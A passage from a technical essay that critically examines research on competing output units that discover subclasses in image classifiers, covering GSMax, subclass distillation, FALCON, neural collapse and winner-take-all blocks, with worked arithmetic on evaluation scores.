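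This claim about pairing needs a count, which the paper doesn't give. If all 192 filters detected edges, with orientations spread evenly over the half circle, and were paired at random, a quarter of the 96 pairs, or about 24, would be within 22.5 degrees of perpendicular. A plot of selected pairs can't show how far the trained network exceeded that number.

Competition within groups would explain even a high count. Two filters for nearly vertical edges respond to the same patches of the image, so they would constantly suppress each other if they shared a group. Perpendicular filters rarely respond strongly to the same patch. The rule therefore favours pairs that are as different as possible, and perpendicular edges meet that condition whether or not the pair represents the concept "edge". Vertical and horizontal edges were also in different groups from the diagonals, so no group represented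 edges of every orientation. With only two units, a group could not have represented even these four. The next layer weighted the two filters in each pair separately, as in any other network, instead of taking their maximum, so it could treat them as unrelated.

Training units in a group to be active together, instead of competing, can also produce groups that people find meaningful. *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (2021) describes a training penalty that makes filters in the same group active in roughly the same area of an image, to encourage them to learn similar concepts.

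### Looking for sub-classes

The main experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. The classes are grouped into 20 super-classes of five. For example, *MLP-KAN* (2024), a paper on a different network design, lists beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale under the super-class "aquatic mammals". Li and colleagues also assembled a subset of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The subset had 66 sub-classes in 10 super-classes, with 84,321 training images and 3,300 test images, all shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

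The network for CIFAR-100 was a 28-layer wide residual network, a strong image classifier at the time. Its main part reduced each image to 640 numbers, which fed 100 units in 20 groups of five, with GSMax applied within each group. The next layer took the largest output from each group, and a final softmax turned these 20 numbers into a prediction of the super-class. Training used only the super-class labels. The control network had the same architecture but without GSMax on the 100 units.

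Li and colleagues ran all the test images through the trained network. For each image, they looked only at the group for its true super-class and counted the unit with the largest activation as the winner. They then named the units by majority vote. Their accuracies are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations, except for the Maxout figure, which they copied from the paper that introduced that network.

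| Network | Labels used in training | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | sub-classes | 61.43% | not available |
| AlexNet | sub-classes | 50.31% ± 0.15 | 47.16% ± 0.41 |
| With GSMax | super-classes | 43.96% ± 0.85 | 35.40% ± 0.62 |
| Control without GSMax | super-classes | 22.47% ± 3.26 | 9.83% ± 1.76 |
| Stated chance level | none | 20.00% | 17.33% |

On CIFAR-100, the network with GSMax scored about 21 points higher than the control, far more than the variation between runs. Li and colleagues conclude that a network can associate a hidden unit with a sub-class "with only association priors", meaning the competition, and that no sub-class concepts emerge without it. They add that the result approaches fully supervised learning. The difference supports the more limited claim that GSMax changed how the units in a group share the images.

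### What the labels supplied

The labels determined which concept each group represented. The maximum over the aquatic mammals group had to be high for aquatic mammals and low for everything else, so that group was very unlikely to represent flowers. The groups also could not all learn the same division of the data, because each had to respond to a different part of it. Competition within each group only had to divide one super-class among five units, and each super-class in CIFAR-100 has exactly five sub-classes.

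Researchers call this weak supervision because the network learns from labels less detailed than the categories it is supposed to find. Both the labels and the group sizes contained information about those categories. In Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments with letter strings, group size alone determined which letter the units represented. Li and colleagues report no run with three or eight units per super-class, so the experiment can't show how GSMax performs when the designer doesn't know the right number.

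Some of the super-classes aren't concepts in any ordinary sense either. CIFAR-100 divides ten kinds of vehicle into "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2". *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (Grcić, Gadetsky and Brbić, 2024) calls this division arbitrary. Because of it, a group trained on "vehicles 1" learns to respond to bicycles, buses, motorcycles, pickup trucks and trains, but not to trams or tractors.

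### How training could divide a class

The labels don't require a group to divide its class. One unit in the aquatic mammals group could respond to every aquatic mammal with an output near 1 while the other four were dead, and the network would still predict the super-class perfectly. GSMax contains no rule that makes units win equally often, so any division must come from the way training proceeds.

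For a picture of an aquatic mammal, training increases the largest output in the group, $p_w$. A small change in the winner's own activation $a_w$, or in the activation $a_j$ of another unit, affects that output at the rates

$$\frac{\partial p_w}{\partial a_w} = p_w(1 - p_w), \qquad \frac{\partial p_w}{\partial a_j} = -\,p_w\,p_j.$$

With outputs of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.03, these are about 0.23 for the winner, −0.15 for the runner-up and −0.02 for the third unit. A training step therefore raises the winner's activation and lowers the others, especially the runner-up's. If a unit starts with a small lead on a picture of a whale, its lead grows for that picture and probably for similar ones. Another unit may start with a small lead on beavers, so several units could each come to win on part of the class, depending on the starting weights.

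The signs reverse for pictures from other super-classes. Training then lowers the leading unit and slightly raises the weaker ones, which may help keep them from dying.

The control's last layer instead took the maximum over the group's unsuppressed activations, so each picture adjusted only the unit with the largest activation. The other four didn't learn from it and could end up dead, as units did in the 1980s networks. If one unit in each group won every picture in its super-class, the majority vote would assign it one of the five sub-classes, and the score would be exactly 20%. The control scored close to that, at 22.47%, so most of its units may have been dead. In that case, the low score is weak evidence about whether the network could distinguish beavers from whales. The 640 numbers below the units might have separated the two animals well, as other work suggests they often do in networks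 trained with broad labels. Li and colleagues don't report how many units won any pictures in either network.

Removing GSMax also removed more than the competition. With GSMax, no unit's output can exceed 1, whereas the control's activations had no upper limit. If the final softmax received the 20 group maxima without rescaling, which is what the description suggests, this difference was large. The best possible input would be 1 for the correct group and 0 for the other 19, and the softmax would give the correct super-class a probability of only

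$$\frac{e}{e + 19} \approx 0.125.$$

Training would continue to push for a clearer winner even after every prediction was right. In the control, a few large activations could bring the probability close to 1, and the training signal would fade. A better control would replace GSMax with the logistic function on each unit, which would keep the limit of 1 and still let units be silent, but remove the competition. This would be simple to build because the logistic function is GSMax with groups of one, and the same maximum over five units would follow it.

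### What a score of 44 per cent means

The stated chance level of 20% is too low for CIFAR-100, because Li and colleagues named the units using the same test images they scored them on. Each super-class has five units and 500 test images, 100 from each of five sub-classes, so picking the winning unit at random would score about 25%. The result of 43.96% is still about 19 points higher, so the overlap between naming and scoring explains only a small part of it.

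But a score well above chance doesn't imply that the network found five sub-classes. Suppose one unit wins all 200 images of dolphins and whales, another wins all 300 images of beavers, otters and seals, and the other three units never win. For each of the two winning units, 100 images are counted as correct, so the group scores 200 out of 500, or 40%, without separating any one kind of animal from all the others. It has only separated animals with flippers and smooth bodies in open water from the rest, or perhaps blue backgrounds from brown ones. A clean division into three parts would score 60%.

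Each sub-class accounts for 1% of the test images, so a score of 43.96% requires the 100 units to have at least 44 different names, an average of just over two per super-class. The score could come from five rough detectors in every group, each right somewhat less than half the time, or from two or three good detectors of broader categories. A table of wins for each unit, like the one for beagles, poodles and terriers at the beginning, would distinguish these cases, but Li and colleagues published only the overall score.

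### An impossible control score

The control's score of 9.83% on the small ImageNet set is lower than the naming procedure allows. A majority vote credits each group with at least as many images as one of its sub-classes contains. The 3,300 test images give each of the 66 sub-classes 50 images, assuming equal shares, so the minimum score for the ten groups is

$$\frac{10 \times 50}{3300} = \frac{10}{66} \approx 15.2\%.$$

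The control's score is below the minimum a majority vote can give, which is a sign that Li and colleagues scored at least this network in some other way. They describe the score as drastically below chance and take it as further evidence that no sub-class concepts emerged.

They may have counted super-class errors by looking for the largest activation among all 66 units instead of only those in the correct group. Any image assigned to the wrong super-class would then probably count as a mistake, and a control with one active unit per group that got the super-class right for 65% of images would score about 0.65 × 15.2%, or 9.9%. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the paper gives no super-class accuracies that could confirm it. One-to-one matching would not explain the figure, since it has the same minimum when there are as many units as sub-classes.

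The interpretation of these results depends on whether Li and colleagues scored the other rows the same way. If super-class errors also lowered the 35.40% for GSMax, its units divided the classes better than that figure suggests, and part of its lead over the control could come from better recognition of super-classes. If the errors lowered only the control's score, the 26-point gap on this dataset compares two different measures. The CIFAR-100 control scored above its minimum of 20%, so we can't tell from its score which method they used there.

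A smaller problem is that the stated chance level of 17.33% weights all super-classes equally, although those with more sub-classes have more test images. Li and colleagues divided one by the number of sub-classes in each super-class and averaged the ten results. Weighting by images gives the 15.2% above. Random winners named using the test data would score higher, at about 22% if each group had as many units as its super-class had sub-classes. The score of 35.40% would still be about 13 points above that.

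### The comparison with supervised networks

Li and colleagues point out that GSMax is about as far behind AlexNet on CIFAR-100 as AlexNet is behind the Maxout network, with gaps of 6 and 11 points respectively. But the Maxout figure is the accuracy of choosing among all 100 classes, and the AlexNet figure appears to be as well. The GSMax procedure, as they describe it, uses the true super-class of every test image, which leaves only five units to choose from. Random guessing is right 1% of the time with 100 options and 20% with five. AlexNet would score higher than 50.31% if it were also given the super-class of each image.

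The underlying networks also differ. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the wide residual network is a much more capable classifier. The natural upper limit for GSMax would be the score of the same wide residual network trained on the sub-class labels and evaluated within the correct super-class, but the paper doesn't include that run.

### Other methods with the same labels

Li and colleagues last revised their paper in January 2017. There seems to be no peer-reviewed version and no replication of the GSMax experiments. The closest independent evidence comes from other methods designed to recover CIFAR-100's sub-classes from its super-class labels.

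A month after that revision, Kilinc and Uysal (2017), in *Auto-clustering Output Layer*, described a very similar network, also with five units for each super-class. It applied one softmax to all 100 units, then summed the outputs in each group instead of taking the maximum. They argue that the units in such a group don't really compete, because once one of them brings the group's total close to 1, the error disappears for all five. With a sum, a picture of a whale raises the activations of every unit in the aquatic mammals group, whereas with GSMax and a maximum it raises only the winner's and lowers the others'. Grcić and colleagues make the related point that all the outputs in the correct group receive the same training signal, so it separates sub-classes only if they belong to different super-classes.

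To create competition, Kilinc and Uysal added two penalties. One grows when two units are active for the same images, and the other grows when some units are much more active than others. Under one-to-one matching, their network placed 55.36% of training images and 37.83% of test images in the correct sub-class. The difference is mostly due to super-class errors. The network predicted the super-class correctly for 97.76% of training images but only about 70% of test images.

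They also ran k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, separately inside each known super-class. It scored 35.70% on the test images, apparently working directly on the pixels. Li and colleagues' naming rule, a majority vote, never gives a lower score than one-to-one matching, so k-means would have scored at least as much under it. If the GSMax score uses the true super-class, then a deep network with competition was at most about 8 points better than clustering pixels. That gain is much smaller than the one over the control, and is probably a better indication of what the network had learned about sub-classes.

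Kilinc and Uysal's experiments with handwritten digits show how much the broad labels can contribute. They trained the network using only labels for whether a digit was below 5, and gave each of the two classes five units. The network separated all ten digits with an error rate of 1.39%, compared with 24.99% for k-means clustering within each class. Kilinc and Uysal then kept the digits 0 to 4 in the first class and removed digits from the second.

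| Digits in the second class | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1.39% |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 3.83% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 4.04% |
| 5, 6 | 16.44% |
| 5 | 26.55% |

Kilinc and Uysal explain that a network that has to distinguish 0 to 4 from five other digits must learn more about the digits' shapes, and that this also helps it tell 0 to 4 apart. Some of the increase may come from the scoring. If a class containing only the digit 5 still had five units, the network would have divided the fives among them, and one-to-one matching would have counted most of them as errors. The choice of broad classes also had a large effect when they assigned digits to the two classes at random 100 times. The median error was 2.04%, but the worst was 24.98%.

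FALCON, the method of Grcić and colleagues, achieves the strongest of these CIFAR-100 results. They score it over all 100 classes with one-to-one matching, which is stricter than Li and colleagues' procedure because it also counts super-class errors.

| Method | Correct on CIFAR-100 test images | Naming rule | True super-class given |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means in each super-class | 35.70% | one-to-one | yes |
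| Kilinc and Uysal | 37.83% | one-to-one | no |
| GSMax | 43.96% | majority vote | yes, as described |
| FALCON | 59.6% | one-to-one | no |
| FALCON's network trained on sub-class labels | 74.5% | one-to-one | no |

FALCON starts from a network that has learned to represent images without labels. For each training image, it finds the 20 most similar images in the same super-class according to that representation, and trains the network to assign them to the same sub-class. It also sharpens each assignment with a softmax over the sub-classes that belong to the correct super-class, and spreads the images evenly over all the sub-classes. Grcić and colleagues gave FALCON the true number of sub-classes. When they used an estimate of 89 instead of 100, the score fell from 59.6% to 54.9%.

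They also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The score was 18.7% without the even spread. It was 22.9% without the similar images and the sharpening, which is about what an arbitrary division within each super-class would give. Without the super-class labels and the sharpening that depends on them, it was still 51.0%. Most of the information about which images belong together therefore came from their similarity in the pretrained representation, and the super-class labels added less than nine points.

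GSMax had no pretrained representation and no information about similar images, yet it scored far higher than FALCON with only super-class labels and an even spread. The more lenient scoring accounts for some of this difference. If the rest is real, it would be the paper's best evidence for competition, because FALCON without the sharpening has nothing that makes one unit in a group win at the others' expense. Confirming it would take a new run of GSMax with names from separate data, a count of how often each unit wins, and a control that keeps outputs between 0 and 1.

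## Subclasses invented inside a labelled class

Li and colleagues didn't report how many of their GSMax units won any pictures. In *Subclass Distillation*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) measured this for a similar network, found that units died, and added a rule to keep them in use.

Müller and colleagues were mainly interested in distillation, which trains a small network (the student) to copy the output probabilities of a large one (the teacher). When the teacher gives a picture of a cat 3% for "dog" and almost nothing for "lorry", the student learns which classes look alike as well as which answer is right. With only two classes, the student learns little about similarity because the teacher's output for each picture amounts to a single number. The researchers therefore gave the teacher several output units for each class, without specifying what each should represent.

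### Adding up the units of a class

Take two classes with five units each. The teacher applies one softmax to all ten activations, so the ten outputs add up to 1, and then sums the five outputs of each class to get the probability of that class. Kilinc and Uysal had used the same arrangement in 2017. It needs no rest state, because the units of the other class take up the total when a class is absent. If $p_k$ is the output of unit $k$ and $C$ is the set of units for the correct class, training reduces the loss

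$$L = -\log P, \qquad P = \sum_{k \in C} p_k.$$

The loss depends only on the sum, $P$. If $P$ is 0.9, the loss is the same whether one unit outputs 0.9 and the other four output 0, or all five output 0.18. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Arbor*, make the same point about merged datasets in which some pictures of ships have a detailed label and others only "cargo ship". Standard training sums the probabilities of all the types of cargo ship, so the broad label doesn't favour any particular way of dividing that total among them.

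### Why units die

The process of training still favours some divisions over others. To see how, write $\log P$ as the logarithm of the sum of $e^{a_k}$ over the correct class, minus the logarithm of the same sum over all the units. The derivative of the first part with respect to the activation $a_k$ is $p_k/P$, and the derivative of the second is $p_k$. For a unit in the correct class, this gives

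$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_k} = \frac{p_k}{P} - p_k = p_k\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

A training step therefore raises the activation of each unit of the correct class in proportion to its output, so the unit with the largest output gains most. A unit of the wrong class lacks the first part, so its activation falls in proportion to its output.

Suppose each class has two units, with outputs of 0.4 and 0.1 for the correct class and 0.3 and 0.2 for the other. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the activations, the first step raises the activations of the two correct units by 0.4 and 0.1. After two steps, the total output for the correct class has risen from 0.50 to 0.74. The leading unit's output rose from 0.40 to 0.65, while the second unit's fell from 0.10 to 0.09, although both steps raised its activation. The activation of a unit with an output of 0.001 would hardly have changed. Once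 $P$ is close to 1, the factor $1 - P$ shrinks the update almost to zero for every unit, so a unit that has fallen behind stays behind.

For a single picture, this only produces a clear winner. A unit dies if the same competing unit leads on nearly every picture of the class. That is probably common early in training, when the network's activations for different pictures are still very similar.

The derivative suggests that summed units do compete until their total is near 1, despite Kilinc and Uysal's objection, and Müller and colleagues' measurements support this. They trained a network with summed units and no further rule, then calculated the entropy of its outputs, which measures how evenly the softmax spreads its total. The entropy averaged 0.13 bits per picture, the same as if one unit were at 0.982 and another at 0.018, so the network was already close to having one winner.

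### A penalty on similar outputs

To keep units from dying, Müller and colleagues added an auxiliary loss that compares the pictures in each training batch with one another. The network's ten activations for picture $i$ form a list of numbers. After shifting the list so that its average is zero and scaling it to a fixed length (1 in the formula below), call it $\hat v_i$. The dot product $\hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j$ is then 1 if two pictures produce the same pattern of activations, and lower the more the patterns differ. For a batch of $n$ pictures, the auxiliary loss is

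$$L_{\text{aux}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e^{\hat v_i \cdot \hat v_j / T}\right) - \frac{1}{T}.$$

It reaches its maximum of 0 when all the pictures produce the same pattern. With $T = 2$, the value used for CIFAR-10, it would be about −0.24 if each class used only one of its five units, and about −0.48 if the pictures were spread evenly over all ten units with a clear winner for each picture. Training adds a multiple of this number to the label loss.

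The auxiliary loss doesn't depend on what the pictures show. Swapping a cat and a bird between two units leaves the loss unchanged, so a random division into equal parts would give as low a loss as a division by species. Any meaning the units acquire must come from the network, which presumably needs smaller weight changes to separate pictures that look different than to separate pictures that look alike.

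Adding the loss made the predictions diverse but less confident, raising the average entropy per picture from 0.13 to 0.42 bits. The label loss produced the clear winners, although Müller and colleagues describe the added loss as making predictions "confident and diverse".

### Ten classes from two labels

Müller and colleagues grouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two artificial classes. The first contained airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the second contained dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They trained a 20-layer network on these two labels, with five units for each label, and scored the units by matching them one-to-one with the original classes. The figures are averages over three runs.

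| Labels in training | Units per class | Auxiliary loss | Correct of two classes | Correct of ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten classes | 1 | no | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| two classes | 1 | no | 94.3% | not applicable |
| two classes | 5 | no | 94.2% | 39.3% ± 4.0 |
| two classes | 5 | yes | 94.2% | 64.6% ± 4.8 |

The auxiliary loss raised the ten-way score by 25 points without changing accuracy on the labels. The assignment of the ten units was chosen on the same images used for scoring, but with thousands of images, chance could have raised the score only slightly. Dividing each artificial class at random would score about 19%, a fifth of the percentage of pictures whose artificial class the network gets right.

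Müller and colleagues also measured the entropy of unit use, which is how evenly the wins are spread over the ten units. It was 1.87 bits without the auxiliary loss and 3.19 bits with it, against a maximum of 3.32. Raising 2 to each measured entropy gives the equivalent number of equally used units, about 3.7 without the loss and 9.1 with it. A network that used exactly four units could score at most 40% under one-to-one matching, since each unit would get credit for one class and each class makes up a tenth of the pictures. The score of 39.3% may therefore mostly reflect dead units, which makes it poor evidence that the network couldn't tell the ten classes apart.

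An even spread alone isn't enough. With only broad labels and a rule for even use, the FALCON network of Grcić and colleagues did little better than an arbitrary division. Their rule concerns the average output over all pictures, so a network can satisfy it by giving every picture the same output for each unit of its class, with no unit clearly winning. The auxiliary loss prevents this because it penalises identical outputs for different pictures. The difference between the two rules probably explains part of the gap between the results, though the datasets and starting networks also differed.

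In the best of the three runs, which scored 70.2%, most errors were confusions among cats, birds and deer, all animals in the same artificial class. Cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart, were in different classes, as were automobiles and trucks, and deer and horses. The two labels therefore directly trained the network to separate several of the most similar-looking pairs, while the units had to separate airplanes from cats, for example, without labels. Müller and colleagues report only this division of the ten classes. Kilinc and Uysal's random divisions of the digits suggest that another choice could have given a very different score.

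They compare the 64.6% with 57.6% for the best label-free method at the time. Their network had an advantage in this comparison because it had learned from its labels which half of the classes each picture belonged to. The averages are also only seven points apart, with standard deviations of about five points each.

### Faces with no fixed number of kinds

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the designers knew that each artificial class had five parts. Müller and colleagues also tried CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels such as blond hair. They trained a network to tell men from women, with ten units for each class, and then compared the units with the labels they had left out of training.

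Some units corresponded to hair colour. The paper plots the share of blond people among the pictures each unit wins, and among the units for women the first and ninth stand out. Müller and colleagues say there are also units for some of the other labels, but they give no score for the match and plot no other label. With 20 units and 39 remaining labels there are 780 pairs, so a few striking matches would be likely even if most units corresponded to nothing in particular. Large differences on this many photographs are unlikely to be pure noise, but they don't show what the typical unit represents.

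Competition also suits these labels poorly because several can apply at once. A woman can be blond, smiling and wearing glasses, but the one winning unit in a group can represent only one of these attributes or some combination of them, so ten units can't represent 39 labels that occur in any mixture.

Grcić and colleagues saw something similar when they set FALCON to find more subclasses than their dataset labelled. FALCON divided ptarmigans by feather colour and efts (young newts) by skin colour. Ptarmigans turn white in winter, so their division may correspond to real variation, but the dataset had no labels to check it against.

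### The same classes in networks without groups

All these networks were built to divide their classes into subclasses. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for the same kind of division in ordinary classifiers, which have one output unit per label and no mechanism that makes units share a class.

An effect called neural collapse gave reason to expect that they would find nothing. If training continues long after a network has stopped making errors on its training pictures, the last-layer activations for all pictures with the same label become nearly identical. If the collapse were complete, a network trained on the label "airplane or dog" would represent airplanes and dogs in the same way, and no later analysis could separate them.

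Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the five labels. The activations gathered into five tight clusters, each made up of two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data. The original classes had also appeared before the five clusters tightened, so the labels seem to have compressed a structure that the network had already found in the pictures.

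To measure how much was left, they reduced the activations within each pair to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar points close together, and split the result into two clusters with k-means. They then used the clusters as labels to train a linear classifier on the full activations. The classifier identified the original class of more than 93% of the test pictures, close to the same network's accuracy when trained on all ten labels. t-SNE can make clusters look cleaner than they are, but this score depends on the true classes of new pictures.

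This is much higher than Müller and colleagues' 64.6%, but the task was easier. Guessing within a known pair is right half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for a class of five. Rescaling so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1 gives about 0.86 for the ordinary network and 0.56 for the one with competing units. The task was also easier because four of the five pairs combined an animal with a vehicle.

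The result was weaker on CIFAR-100 with its official super-classes, whose members do look alike. In "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. In another super-class, crabs and lobsters were mixed together. When Yang and colleagues merged the 100 classes at random instead, the sub-classes separated much better.

The structure also depends on the network and its training. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design. It was more distinct with some learning rates and weight penalties than with others.

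A theorem in the paper suggests how subclasses can separate without competition. The network in the theorem has one hidden layer and learns from points in four clusters, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1. The cluster centres are at right angles to each other, and there are far more dimensions than points. If a hidden unit starts with a positive response to a cluster labelled +1, training strengthens that response at a rate proportional to its square, while a negative response weakens. About a quarter of the units start with a positive response to the first such cluster and a negative response to the second, which is enough to drive the two clusters apart in the hidden layer. Each unit amplifies its own starting weights. Nothing leads one particular unit to represent the first cluster and another the second, and the difference between the clusters is spread over many units.

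This suggests that competition plays a modest role. The information that separates the subclasses often exists in the network anyway, and competition makes it available as the values of single units. It may also have existed in the GSMax control, whose units scored poorly. A unit has practical advantages over a cluster found afterwards, because the prediction passes through it and a researcher can set it to zero to see what changes. To test whether competition also improves the division, someone would need to run k-means on the last hidden layer of Müller and colleagues' ordinary two-class network and compare the result with 64.6%. Their paper doesn't include this comparison.

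### Subclasses taken from an ordinary teacher

Müller and colleagues showed that the invented subclasses help a student network. A small network trained on the two CIFAR-10 labels reached 89.1% accuracy. Copying the two class probabilities of an ordinary teacher raised this to 90.1%, and copying all ten outputs of a teacher with subclasses raised it to 91.4%, about the same as training the student on the ten true classes (91.3%). For men and women in CelebA, the student's error rate fell from 1.83% with ordinary distillation to 1.70% with subclasses, although the 1.70% had a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points.

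These gains may not mean that the units represent something real. In *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024) left the teacher unchanged and constructed subclasses from its last-layer activations. Within each class, they found the directions in which the activations vary most, mixed these directions with a random rotation, and divided the class probability among the subclasses using a softmax over each picture's position along the rotated directions. There is no particular reason for a randomly rotated direction to correspond to a concept.

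They tested the method on CIFAR-100 with its labels reduced to two, odd and even class numbers. The table gives the accuracy on those two labels for two different students of the same teacher.

| Targets for the student | ResNet-56 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| the two class probabilities | 72.87% | 72.16% |
| k-means clusters | 77.03% | 69.4% |
| t-SNE and k-means, as in Yang and colleagues | 77.39% | 72.19% |
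| Loo and colleagues' directions | 79.91% | 75.21% |
| the 100 true classes | 86.42% | 76.59% |

The true classes were the best targets here, so real subclasses have value. But in one CIFAR-10 comparison, the constructed directions gave 93.99%, compared with 93.23% for the ten true classes. On six text datasets, the new method roughly matched Müller and colleagues' method or beat it by up to 1.85 points, without retraining the teacher. A better student is therefore weak evidence that its teacher's units match concepts.

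Loo and colleagues found that it often helps to discard the directions the teacher uses to separate its classes before looking for variation within a class. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a much larger model, trained to match photographs of organisms with the text of their taxonomic names. Differences in appearance within a species survived training, in directions at right angles to the differences between species. The paper attributes this partly to the names, which include the taxonomic hierarchy. It also notes that theories of neural collapse usually assume more dimensions than classes and equally common classes, which a large collection of species is unlikely to satisfy. Both results suggest that variation within a class can persist in directions that the labels do little to constrain.

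### What more labels can settle

Detailed labels for some subclasses do not ensure that a network will separate out the rest. Mohammad and Younis studied datasets in which 90% of the labels are broad and one class in each super-class, which they call novel, never gets a detailed label. Under standard training, the network assigns pictures of the novel class to another class in the same super-class that does have detailed labels. On datasets of cars, birds and aircraft, seven existing classifiers recognised at most 17% of the novel pictures as belonging to the super-class but to none of its labelled classes.

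Their method adds one extra output for "unknown type" to each affected super-class, and uses the label counts to estimate how often a labelled type would have received only the broad label. It recognised 76% to 85% of the novel pictures on the same datasets, and 68% on a harder set of species photographs. It adds only one output per super-class because, when there are two novel classes, the labels determine their combined probability but not how to divide it, no matter how many labels the sibling classes have.

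A second set of broad labels can help where more labels of the same kind can't. Grcić and colleagues regrouped the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, for example replacing "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2" with personal and transit vehicles. They labelled half of the training pictures by the official grouping and the other half by the new one. FALCON scored 56.0% and 56.6% when trained on each half alone, and 61.5% when trained on both. Part of the gain came from having twice as many pictures, but with the same number of pictures, accuracy was still 7% higher with both groupings than with the new one alone. Two sub-classes that share a label in one grouping may have different labels in the other, so the network learns to separate them directly, as Müller and colleagues' network learned to separate cats from dogs using two labels.

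## Winner-take-all blocks in image classifiers

GSMax and subclass distillation put competing units near the end of a network, where the labels tied each group to a class. Another line of work uses competing units in the hidden layers, in place of the usual activation function. Each group, which these papers call a block, is free to represent anything that helps the prediction. In *DISCOVER*, Panousis and Chatzis (2023) trained image classifiers with such blocks on ImageNet and then used an image-text model to name the units.

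### From a fixed winner to a random one

In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues divided hidden layers into pairs of units. The unit with the larger weighted sum passes it to the next layer unchanged, even if it is negative, and the other outputs zero. Each unit in a pair has its own outgoing weights, whereas maxout passes on only the largest value, through a single set of weights. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition* (2018), Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis replaced the fixed rule with a random draw that favours the unit with the larger activation. In a small network for handwritten digits, these random pairs had an error rate of 1.31%, compared with 1.38% for maxout pairs and 1.60% for ordinary units.

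A group's outgoing weights affect what its units are likely to represent. With maxout, the next layer can't distinguish the units in a group, which puts some pressure on them to represent versions of the same thing. Taking the maximum over each GSMax group had the same effect. Winner-take-all groups have separate outgoing weights for each unit, so the next layer can distinguish which unit won, and a group can contain one unit for beagles and another for buses. Competition favours such a pair because the two units rarely need to be active at the same time. Separate weights therefore remove one reason for the units in a group to have anything in common.

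There is good evidence that different inputs activate different units. Srivastava and colleagues trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and then tested them on 0 to 4. The error rate was 6.12% with competing pairs of units, 16.63% with ordinary rectified units and 57.84% with logistic ones, so the networks with competing pairs forgot less during the second stage of training. The researchers also listed the units that were active for at least 90% of the examples of each digit. Similar-looking digits such as 3 and 8 shared more of these units than 1 and 2 did, and digits shared far fewer units after training than before.

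A similar measurement by Panousis and colleagues is less convincing. For each digit, they found which unit in each two-unit group won most often, and they report that any two digits had the same winner in fewer than half of the groups. They call this overlap low and take it as strong evidence that the winners encode differences between digits. But with two units per group, unrelated winners would agree half the time. The average overlap also can't fall below 44%, because however two units divide ten digits, at least 20 of the 45 pairs of digits will share a winner. Overlaps just under half mean that most groups divided the digits about evenly, but they don't show that the digits sharing a winner resembled each other.

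### How DISCOVER draws a winner

Panousis and Chatzis mostly used DeiT, an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together in a series of layers. An extra list of numbers, the class token, collects information about the whole picture. Every layer contains a small network with an activation function, GELU, in the middle. Panousis and Chatzis replaced GELU with random winner-take-all, keeping the number of units the same. In the smaller version of DeiT, the 768 units at this point in a layer could form 96 groups of eight or 48 groups of sixteen.

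A softmax over the group gives each unit's probability of winning. For the earlier activations of 2, 1 and −1, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The winner passes on its activation and the others output zero, so the group outputs (2, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, −1). One unit always wins, even if every activation is negative. The network still draws winners at random after training, and Panousis and Chatzis average its predictions over four draws. The same photograph can therefore have different winners on different runs, which is a problem if the winner is meant to identify a breed of dog.

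Random draws also cause trouble in training. A slight change in the weights usually leaves the winner the same, so the draw gives no direct indication of how to adjust them. The solution is a technique called straight-through Gumbel-softmax:

1. Take the logarithm of each unit's probability of winning.
2. For each unit, draw a random number $V$ between 0 and 1 and add $g = -\log(-\log V)$ to the logarithm.
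3. Let the unit with the largest sum win. With this kind of noise, each unit wins exactly as often as its softmax probability requires.
4. Calculate a soft version of the choice by dividing the sums by a temperature of 0.67 and applying a softmax.
5. Use the hard choice to make the prediction, but calculate the weight changes as if the network had used the soft one.

Here is one such draw for the three units above:

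| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.35 | −1.35 | −3.35 |
| Random number $V$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Noise $g$ | 0.09 | 1.50 | 0.37 |
| Sum | −0.26 | 0.15 | −2.98 |
| Hard choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft choice | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.006 |

Unit 2 wins this draw even though unit 1 has the larger activation. The temperature affects only the soft choice, so it changes how training spreads its adjustments but not how often each unit wins.

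To see what the losers learn, write $s_i$ for the soft choice, $a_i$ for the activation and $y_i$ for the output of unit $i$. Let $c_i = a_i\,\partial L/\partial y_i$, which estimates how the loss $L$ would change if unit $i$ passed on its activation. The soft choice then contributes

$$\frac{s_i}{0.67}\Big(c_i - \sum_j s_j c_j\Big)$$

to the derivative of the loss with respect to $a_i$. Training raises the activation of a losing unit if letting it through would have reduced the loss by more than the weighted average for the group. In the pairs of Srivastava and colleagues, a losing unit learned nothing from that input. Here the factor in front of the bracket is 0.52 for unit 1 but only 0.009 for unit 3, so a unit that is far behind still learns very slowly.

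### A penalty on confident winners

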